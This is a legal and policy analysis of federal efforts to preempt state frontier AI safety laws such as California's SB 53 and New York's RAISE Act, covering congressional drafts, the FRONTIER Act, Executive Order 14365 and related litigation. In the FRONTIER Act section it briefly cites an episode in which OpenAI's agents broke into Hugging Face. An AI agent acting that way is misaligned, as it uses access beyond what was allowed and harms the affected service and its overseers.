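The preemption clause in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would have stopped states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It left alone general laws, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, and laws on anything that happens "upon or after the deployment" of a model. News coverage made the preemption sound broader. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described a three-year freeze on state AI laws.

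It is unclear how much of SB 53 the draft would have displaced. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Trahan's office stating that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft made no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. In a lawsuit, the wording of the statute would have counted for far more than a sponsor's explanatory document. The draft probably would have preempted SB 53's safety framework requirement, because a framework deals largely with how a company develops its models. But California could have argued that the rules on transparency reports and safety incidents concern activity upon or after deployment, since a transparency report is due when a developer releases a model and many safety incidents involve models already in use.

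The federal duties resembled California's. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers would have had to publish a report with each new model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as SB 53 does, while New York gives them 72 hours. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. Unlike any state law, the draft would also have required large developers to hire a federally licensed outside organization to judge whether they had complied and whether their safeguards were adequate. Employees who reported violations of federal AI law would have been protected from retaliation.

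The bar on state laws, the safety rules and the outside assessments would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The whistleblower protection had no end date. If Congress had enacted the draft in December 2026 and then let the bar lapse, California and New York could probably have resumed enforcement in December 2029, because a preempted statute stays on the books. A company that had dismantled its state compliance work would have had to rebuild it.

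Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI safety rules, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 the same two members introduced a narrower bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own AI purchases. Unlike the June draft, the bill has no expiry date.

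The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets. The clause itself is less clear because of the word "new". It could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, in which case SB 53 would survive. It could also mean obligations beyond those in the federal act, or any that state AI statutes have created. The clause bars states from *enforcing* such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing statutes. A court would probably agree with the sponsors that it does, but a state attorney general would have a respectable argument that it does not.

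The timetable would strengthen that argument. The bar on state laws has no delayed start, so it would apply from enactment. The federal duty to publish a safety framework would begin a year later, along with the audit and registration requirements, and the Commerce Department would have up to 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. If the bar covers existing laws, there would be months in which no government could require a developer to have a safety framework or report most incidents. California could argue that Congress is unlikely to have intended this gap, and so must have meant to spare the laws already in force.

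On the sponsors' reading, the three state laws would lose most of their provisions. The clause expressly includes registration requirements connected with catastrophic risk, so New York would probably lose its disclosure statement as well as its incident reports. Illinois would lose its audit requirement. SB 53's ban on retaliation against whistleblowers would probably remain, since it does not concern disclosure by the developer, auditing or incident reporting. California might also try to keep enforcing the duty to *follow* a published framework, arguing that following a framework is different from disclosing it. That would be harder if the state could no longer require the framework.

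For most large developers, the federal replacement would be stricter than what it displaced:

- Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as in New York. Theft of model weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. An episode like OpenAI's in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, would be more likely to qualify than under SB 53.
- An independent auditor would check every year whether a large developer had complied with its framework. The rules on the auditor's independence closely follow Illinois's.
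- The largest developers would also have to let a federally licensed organization assess whether their safeguards were adequate, at least every six months.
- Breaking the disclosure, reporting, audit or assessment rules would cost up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. A breach lasting 30 days could cost $30 million. SB 53 has the same $1 million figure but no rule that each day counts.
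- The secretary of commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime carrying up to 10 years in prison.

The bill also draws the line between large and small developers differently from California and New York. It would define a large frontier developer as one that, over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over three years is in the upper tier in both states, but the federal bill would not require it to write a safety framework. A new lab with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would have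 to write one under the federal bill but would not be in the upper tier in either state.

State attorneys general who opted in would receive incident reports and could sue for the federal penalties. However, if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop while the federal case was pending. The federal government could therefore protect a company by filing a weak case and letting it move slowly.

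Narrowing the bill's preemption of state laws won over at least one critic. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, now backs the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the remaining preemption and to the loss of the June draft's whistleblower protection. Without that protection, an employee could report an incident to the federal government through the bill's own channel and then be fired for it, according to an online forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*. The gap would matter most in New York, whose frontier AI law has no whistleblower provision.

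The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in early September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

### The Senate talks

In September, Senators Cruz, John Thune (the majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating their own bill. Outside budget reconciliation, a bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed Democratic votes to pass preemption, which gave Klobuchar leverage over the bill's other provisions.

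*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports the bill's terms as Senate aides and others described them to Reuters. The bill would override state AI laws. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

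No text had been published, so it was unclear whether the override covered only frontier safety or much more. The proposal would still clearly have set a ceiling on state rules, and its own requirements could have been demanding. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a company release any model as long as it follows its own framework and makes the required disclosures. A federal power to block a release would constrain companies much more. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess and said in September that he might hold one. No bill from the talks had become law by early December.

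### Uniform rules or state authority

Supporters of uniform rules include the White House, Rep. Jay Obernolte and many AI companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a single national framework based on risk. Supporters usually argue that fifty sets of rules would slow companies down and favor those rich enough to hire lawyers in every state. A developer also trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can in effect set policy for people who never voted for its legislators.

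The first half of that argument is fairly weak for frontier safety, because only three states have such laws and a company can comply with all of them at once. A better argument is that the federal government can do things states can't. It has classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, and its laboratories employ people who can judge whether a model would help someone build a bomb. It can also stop a dangerous model everywhere on the same day. Trahan's office made a version of this case for the June draft, arguing that frontier standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level".

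The other side includes the state attorneys general, ARI and several AI safety groups. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor of state law into a federal ceiling and leave states unable to respond to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said in the same article that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to doing that than the 2025 moratorium, at least on paper.

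A ceiling also depends on continued federal enforcement. The 2025 budget law, which passed without its proposed AI moratorium, cut the penalty for missing federal fuel economy standards to zero but left the bar on state standards in place, so states cannot fill the gap. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by letting state attorneys general sue, but a later Congress could remove that power or cut the penalties while keeping the preemption. Courts could create a similar gap. The forum post calls it a bold bet to displace named state laws with a federal scheme that might not survive judicial review.

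The FRONTIER Act takes its 10^26 threshold and much of its definition of catastrophic risk from the state laws, along with New York's reporting deadline and Illinois's audit. Had the 2025 moratorium passed, Congress would have had much less state law to draw on. This is a strong argument for letting states legislate first, but a weaker one for keeping every state rule once a good federal one exists. A federal floor is an attempt to avoid choosing between state and federal rules.

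### After the November elections

Two House proposals outlined on November 19, 2026, sixteen days after the midterm elections, would let states keep AI rules stronger than the federal ones. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs and Don Beyer are Democrats from California and Virginia, and Celeste Maloy is a Republican from Utah.

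This was a reversal for Trahan, whose July bill was written to displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Timing partly explains it. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not passed by then must be reintroduced in the next one. A sponsor who publishes a summary in late November, before the bill's text, is mostly preparing for the next Congress and no longer has to keep this one's compromise together. Preemption had also been the most criticized part of both her earlier texts.

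If either proposal became law, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would remain in force, and developers would have federal duties as well as state ones. Companies and states could still argue over which rule is stronger. A 72-hour reporting deadline is plainly stronger than a 15-day one, but it is harder to rank a state rule requiring a detailed public framework against a federal rule requiring a confidential assessment by experts. Congress would have to specify in the final wording whether courts compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision.

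State AI laws face some risk during the lame duck, the remaining weeks of the session, when defeated and retiring members still vote. Congress was still working on this year's defense bill in early December, and leaders could try again to attach preemption to it. As in 2025, they would need Democratic votes in the Senate to pass the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on November 29 that the Electronic Privacy Information Center had contested every federal preemption move since the previous December.

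A company following the defense bill should read the final text rather than reports about it. The most important details are whether a preemption clause covers enforcement of existing laws, which duties it names and when it takes effect. If Congress passes no such clause by January 3, the pending bills will lapse two days after New York's RAISE Act takes effect.

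## The executive branch campaign since December 2025

After the defense bill talks failed, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, dated December 11, 2025. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), sets out a policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. Until Congress creates one, the order directs federal officials to act against state laws that conflict with that policy.

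An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It cannot preempt a state law, and Trump's order does not purport to, as Bullock explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025). The order instructs only federal officials, so signing it did not change developers' obligations to California. It could change those obligations only if one of the actions it directs led to a court ruling, a valid federal rule, an act of Congress or the state backing down.

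A draft that leaked in November 2025 criticized two state laws by name, SB 53 and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It also mocked the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. The signed version mentions only the Colorado law. Bullock thought this lowered the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

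| Tool | Legal authority | Due | Progress by early December 2026 | Effect on a developer's duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | The Justice Department's power to sue | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; the department has backed xAI in two lawsuits | None unless a court blocks the law or the state backs down |
| Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws | Commerce's functions in communications policy | March 11, 2026 | Missed the deadline; no list known | None |
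| Conditions on broadband grants | The statute that created the grants | March 11, 2026 | Missed the deadline; no notice known | None unless the state gives way |
| Conditions on other grants | Each grant program's own statute | No deadline | Unclear | None unless the state gives way |
| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | Not stated; possibly the Communications Act | 90 days after the Commerce list | Depends on the Commerce list | A valid final rule could preempt state law |
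| FTC policy statement | Section 5 of the FTC Act | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1; no final version known | None, because it is guidance |
| Legislative recommendation | The president's power to propose laws | No deadline | Published in March 2026 | None unless Congress enacts it |

### The Litigation Task Force

The attorney general set up the Task Force a day before the deadline. The memo that created it, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), gives it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. Its members come from the department's leadership offices, the Civil Division and the Office of the Solicitor General, which represents the government in the Supreme Court. The memo does not name any laws to challenge, and the members are to consult White House advisers about which to choose.

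The Task Force has no new legal power, since the department could already sue states in federal court. To stop a state from enforcing its law, the Task Force must still persuade a judge that the law is invalid. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, and also allows any other ground the attorney general finds.

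Bullock expected the Task Force to find few strong cases, because there were few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with and a company with a strong preemption claim could have sued on its own. He also doubted that the commerce argument would defeat the frontier laws. The Justice Department's first case fits his assessment, because it relied on neither of the two arguments the order suggested.

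### The Commerce list and federal grants

The order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies "onerous" laws and those the Task Force should consider challenging. At a minimum, the evaluation must identify laws that require AI models to alter their truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in a way that violates the Constitution, including the First Amendment. The order does not name SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, but all three consist largely of disclosure and reporting duties, so the second category could cover them.

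Commerce missed its March 11 deadline to publish the list and set the broadband conditions, and had still done neither by April 24, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). It does not appear to have done either since, which would mean it has not officially identified any of the three frontier laws as onerous. Being listed would not affect a law's validity. But the missing list has held up much of the campaign, because the order makes states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money, and the FCC's 90 days start when the list is published.

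The broadband money comes from the same $42 billion program that senators fought over in 2025. Under the order, states could lose only the part they planned to spend on something other than building networks, which Bullock estimates at more than $21 billion nationwide. It is unclear whether Commerce can legally withhold that money over AI laws, because Congress set the formula for dividing the funds and did not mention AI. The order's stated justification is that fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects, a claim Bullock finds hard to take seriously.

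A recent precedent would help states. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down the Transportation Department's requirement that states help enforce immigration law to receive transport grants. The court held that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on conditional spending. The broadband statute, however, exempts these funding decisions from the usual law on agency procedure and allows a court to overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to argue that their claims fall outside those limits.

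The order also directed every agency to consider adding similar conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that had already passed a conflicting law could keep its funding by signing a binding agreement not to enforce that law during the grant period.

Such an agreement could relieve a developer of enforcement without a court ruling or a legislative vote. If California signed one covering SB 53, its attorney general would have to stop seeking penalties. But the statute would still be valid, whistleblowers could still sue under it, and the state could resume enforcement when the grant ended. There is no sign that California, New York or Illinois has signed one. Bullock quotes two commentators who argued in 2025 that rich states like California and New York could afford to lose the broadband money and keep their laws, while small conservative states with large rural populations could not.

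### The FCC and the FTC

Of the order's assignments, the one to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bears most directly on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The order directs the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. If the FCC had the power to issue such a standard, a final rule would preempt those laws without a new statute.

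The FCC probably lacks the power to preempt state AI laws. The order does not identify a statute that gives it this power. The Communications Act lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Bullock cites a paper by Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preempting state AI laws but concluded that the FCC was "highly unlikely" to succeed. The commission would also have to propose a rule, take comments and defend the result in court. Even a quick proceeding would leave developers subject to state obligations for many months.

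The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) got further, proposing a policy statement on July 1, 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline. The order required the statement to explain when Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. The FTC accepted comments until July 31 and does not appear to have issued a final version.

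Under the proposal, as Arnold & Porter (2026) describes it, a company may be deceiving its customers if it steers a model's outputs toward an undisclosed objective instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect. The law firm Steptoe notes that the objective could be compliance with a state AI law. The FTC (2026) gives the example of Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state had repealed and replaced seven weeks earlier. The agency argues that federal law "impliedly" preempts such a statute to the extent the two conflict.

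One weakness of the preemption theory is that, if the deception lies in hiding the objective, a company can obey both laws by telling users about the objective. Bullock made a similar point before the FTC published anything on the question, and as far as he could tell, the commission had never used the prohibition on deception to preempt a state consumer protection or civil rights law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that the commission could not preempt state AI laws that Congress had not displaced. A policy statement announces how an agency reads a statute, so a company could cite this one in court, but it would not excuse the company from obeying state law.

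The theory also fits the frontier laws badly, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't tell a developer what its model must output. A determined lawyer might argue that they do so indirectly, by requiring a developer to keep the promises in its safety framework. If the framework promises that the model will refuse to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, the model will withhold information that may be true. But the developer chose that safeguard and described it in a public document, so it is hard to call the objective undisclosed.

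### The recommendation to Congress

The order also directed two White House advisers to draft a federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. They published it in March 2026, and Axios described the four-page document as "more a list of priorities than a concrete, prescriptive plan".

The order barred the advisers from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. Frontier safety was not among these exceptions, though officials could add "other topics" later. Bullock warns that the exceptions restrict only the recommendation, so the Task Force could still sue over a child safety law and an agency could still withhold a grant because of one.

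### How Colorado's law was replaced

The Colorado law that Trump singled out, SB 24-205, differed greatly from SB 53. It passed in 2024 and applied to AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. It required their developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination, including unintended differences in outcome. Both industry and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the law, disliked it. Lawmakers postponed it until June 30, 2026.

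On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes AI systems as instruments of "enlightenment and free expression". According to the National Law Review, one of its main arguments is that the Colorado law would force developers to redesign their models' outputs to match the state's preferred views.

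The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. This was apparently the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law. The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits when a state can treat people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. It argued that the state was compelling companies to discriminate, because they could prevent unintended differences in outcome only by taking those characteristics into account. It also objected that the law exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

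Neither argument depended on Trump's order or any other federal AI policy. They also have little to do with the frontier laws, which do not regulate discrimination.

On the day the department moved to join, it filed a joint motion with xAI and Weiser to pause the suit because Colorado's legislature might soon amend or replace the law. In the motion, Weiser committed not to enforce the law, or any replacement, "until after the rulemaking process has concluded" (StateScoop, 2026). Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the motion on April 27. His order ruled out penalties and investigations for alleged violations that occurred no later than 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops enforcement of a law while the court decides whether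 the law is valid. xAI had not yet moved for one, so the pause had no fixed end date.

Chung did not find that the law was probably unconstitutional, or consider whether federal law preempted it. The state had agreed to the pause.

Lawmakers then introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and it passed the Senate on May 7 and the House on May 9, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). It became law on May 14 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026), 35 days after xAI sued.

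The replacement is narrower but still imposes duties, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* summarizes the main ones. Companies must tell people when an automated system is used in an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. The person can ask the company to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human review the decision. Developers must document their tools' limitations and known risks. Until the end of 2029, companies get a chance to fix violations before the state can penalize them.

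This law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as the RAISE Act. Weiser's office published draft rules on October 6 and scheduled a hearing for October 26. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that month that enforcement was still suspended. The litigation had not ended either. HR Dive (2026) reported that Chung's order required xAI to seek an injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a new law.

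### Losing a law without a ruling

Colorado gave up its original law although no court had ruled on it and Congress had not preempted it. A state can do this even if the legal case against its law is weak, because officials may prefer a compromise to years of litigation.

The law had few defenders, and the governor wanted it gone so much that he had supported federal preemption of state AI laws, against the position of most of his party. A state working group had already outlined a framework that the replacement resembled. The suit and the federal intervention probably hurried lawmakers along, but the Justice Department does not deserve most of the credit for replacing the law.

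Axios reported in April that the White House had also intervened in Republican-led states to alter pending AI bills it disliked. The effect on states overall seems limited. In June, six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more. The three states with frontier laws have shown little interest in retreating. Since the order, New York has finished its overhaul of the RAISE Act and Illinois has passed a law stricter than California's.

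The timing in Colorado matters to companies as much as the outcome, because the original law never took effect and so nobody could have violated it. In April, before the pause, Proskauer (2026) advised employers to prepare for the June 30 date while watching the litigation. SB 53, by contrast, has applied since January 1, 2026. If California agreed to stop enforcing it tomorrow, a developer could still be liable for its conduct over the previous eleven months unless the agreement or a new statute also covered that period.

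The Colorado case also shows the difference between a court-ordered pause and a promise of leniency. Chung's order protected conduct during the pause even if xAI later lost. When the attorney general's office published its draft rules for the replacement law in October, it offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies came into compliance. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions. The Chamber thus acknowledged that a regulator's stated restraint leaves companies' legal duty in place. It asked instead for a delay of at least twelve months, a grace period or staged deadlines.

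### When the state fights back

Minnesota took the opposite approach from Colorado. Effective August 1, 2026, it banned AI tools that make realistic nude images from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

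Minnesota defended the law, and xAI failed to stop it from taking effect. The court refused an emergency order on July 31 because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed and filed its motion only three days before the effective date. On September 4 the court also refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because of the delay, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. It found that xAI faced no irreparable harm and that the public interest strongly favored the state. It did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim. xAI appealed the same day.

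Federal support had not made the law any less binding. The reasoning also matters to a developer considering a challenge to the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. A company that waited until late December to ask a court to block it would have delayed about nine months, three times as long as xAI did in Minnesota. A New York judge need not follow the Minnesota decision, but courts tend to doubt that harm is urgent when the challenger has waited so long.

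### No known challenge to the frontier laws

Neither the Task Force nor any developer is known to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 by early December 2026. The closest case concerns a different California law, which requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data. xAI challenged it, a district court refused to block it, and California has asked the federal appeals court to uphold that refusal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

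No lawsuit has been filed against the frontier laws, but one still could be. In *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues thought the government's intervention might encourage companies to challenge other state laws. The effective date of the New York and Illinois laws also gives potential challengers a reason to act soon. But a board meeting in mid-December 2026 would face only a possible challenge. It would have no court order to rely on, and no pending case could produce one by January 1.

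### The administration's position on frontier safety

The administration softened its public tone on frontier safety between the leaked draft and the signed order, but there is little evidence of a larger change during 2026. The draft attributed state laws such as SB 53 to a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning an attempt by established companies to use regulation against their rivals. The signed order omitted that accusation, which Bullock saw as a minor win for people worried about catastrophic risk. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had taken such risks seriously, but its March 2026 recommendations to Congress proposed no federal equivalent of the state safety frameworks.

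Suspicion of large AI companies persisted into October. Some of them had asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption so that they could slow down AI development together. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That dispute was about competition law and does not show whether the administration would sue over SB 53. The Justice Department has said that it will not use prosecutions to create new AI rules. Addicting Info notes that this leaves state attorneys general and private lawsuits as the main means of enforcement for now.

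## Whether the frontier laws would survive a court challenge

A developer that sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act could make three main arguments: that federal law or policy already displaces the act, that the act burdens commerce in other states, and that it forces companies to speak. Only the compelled speech argument has a realistic chance of success, and it threatens some provisions much more than others.

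### Federal policy without a federal statute

No federal statute sets safety rules for frontier models, so a challenger claiming preemption today would have to rely mostly on the administration's policy. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020). Kansas had convicted three unauthorized workers of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms when they took jobs. They argued that the state was interfering with federal immigration enforcement. The Court answered that the Supremacy Clause makes federal laws supreme, not the priorities of federal officials. By the same reasoning, the preference for lightly regulated AI in Trump's December 2025 order does not displace SB 53. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* reaches the same conclusion about the order.

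A challenger's best reply is a 2003 case in which the Supreme Court held that presidential policy preempted a California disclosure law because the law interfered with the president's agreements with foreign governments. The law required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The administration presents AI as a matter of global competition, so it could claim a similar interest. But an order addressed to federal officials is not an agreement with a foreign government, and in 2008 the Court described the earlier cases as narrow.

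A federal agency's rule could preempt the state laws only if Congress had given the agency power over the subject. The rule would also have to be binding, which usually requires public notice and comment, and either conflict with the state provision or validly exclude state regulation. Since 2024, courts have decided for themselves how much power a statute gives an agency, rather than deferring to the agency.

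The FCC has already lost one preemption case because it lacked authority. When it repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it said it had no power to impose them but also tried to stop states from adopting their own. A federal appeals court struck down that ban in 2019 because an agency that cannot regulate a subject cannot preempt state regulation of it.

SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The RAISE Act has no such clause, but the Supremacy Clause would produce the same result in New York. A more important exemption in SB 53 covers developers to the extent that the act "strictly conflicts" with their contracts with federal bodies. If a defense contract barred a developer from telling anyone outside the Pentagon about an incident, the contract would override California's 15-day reporting rule. The administration could therefore free individual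 contractors from parts of SB 53 without going to court. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, contains no such exemption.

Both states can also accept a federal standard for incident reports if it is at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead, but breaking it would violate the state act. New York would also still require copies of the reports. This option makes it harder to argue that the state reporting rules obstruct federal policy.

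### How Congress would have to write an override

Congress clearly has the power to displace the frontier laws, because companies sell AI models across state lines, but *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) limits how it can do so. In that case, New Jersey wanted to allow sports betting, which a 1992 federal statute barred states from authorizing. The Supreme Court struck down the statute under the anti-commandeering doctrine, which bars Congress from giving orders to state legislatures.

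Under *Murphy*, a valid preemption clause must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and must regulate private actors rather than states. It does not have to mention private actors. The Airline Deregulation Act, for example, is worded as a ban on state laws, but in effect it gives airlines a right to set fares and routes without state interference.

Hung (2026) examines the failed 2025 moratorium under this doctrine and sees continuing pressure to shift authority from the states to the federal government. Opponents of a similar moratorium could compare it to the betting statute, because it would restrict states without creating federal rules for developers. Supporters could reply that the moratorium would give developers a right to build and sell AI free of AI-specific state rules. The supporters are probably right, since *Murphy* does not require Congress to regulate an industry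 before freeing it from state regulation.

The FRONTIER Act would be easier to defend, because it imposes duties on developers and bars states from adding to them. Congress cannot order state attorneys general to enforce the federal rules, and the Act leaves that choice to them. Congress also could not order New York to repeal the RAISE Act. For a developer, the practical test is whether the federal clause gives it a right it could raise as a defense if the state sued.

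### Effects outside the state

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have inferred from this a limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. It mainly bars states from discriminating against out-of-state business, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply the same thresholds to developers wherever they are based, so a challenger would have to rely on the laws' effects in other states.

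*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) shows why such effects are not enough. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the ban mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a law with such large effects outside the state was almost automatically invalid, but all nine justices rejected that rule. Many ordinary state laws affect businesses elsewhere, and a company that sells in a state can generally expect to follow that state's rules.

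Even after *Ross*, a court can still strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. That test comes from a 1970 precedent, *Pike v. Bruce Church*. In *Ross*, four justices would have let the pork producers pursue a claim under it, and six supported keeping the test in some form.

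The venture capital firm a16z argued in 2025 that some state AI proposals would fail it, because they impose costs nationwide and leave developers few ways to reduce them. An article on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests that AI might differ from pork because farmers can build separate pens for pigs destined for California, but a lab cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. A state law that changes how the lab trains its model therefore affects customers everywhere.

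That argument would be stronger against a law that dictated how developers train their models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave those choices to each company, which can train one model and publish one framework for the whole country. The extra cost is mostly for documentation, testing and legal work. A court is unlikely to find that cost clearly excessive for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, given that the laws are meant to prevent mass deaths.

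In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) concedes that *Ross* weakened the dormant Commerce Clause as a tool against state laws. He proposes a separate doctrine against laws that close off national markets, fragment a subject that needs one national rule or hinder established federal policy. His main precedent is *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which Washington State had refused to let a man run a bus line between Seattle and Portland because it thought existing service was enough.

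New York's registration rule comes closest to the one in *Buck*, but a developer only has to file its statement and pay its share of the costs to qualify. The act does not let the state reject a developer on the ground that the market already has enough AI companies. Frazier presents his doctrine as a synthesis of older cases that still needs debate, so a company could not safely rely on it.

Unlike New York's RAISE Act, SB 53 is not limited to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Read literally, it would cover a developer with no connection to California, and *Ross* does not protect a state that directly regulates transactions wholly outside its borders. A court would probably read the act more narrowly rather than strike it down. A developer with staff or customers in California would gain little from this argument.

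### When the state can make a company speak

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the outcome of a challenge often depends on how strictly a court reviews the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Courts usually review rules on commercial speech less strictly. Under the *Central Hudson* test, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

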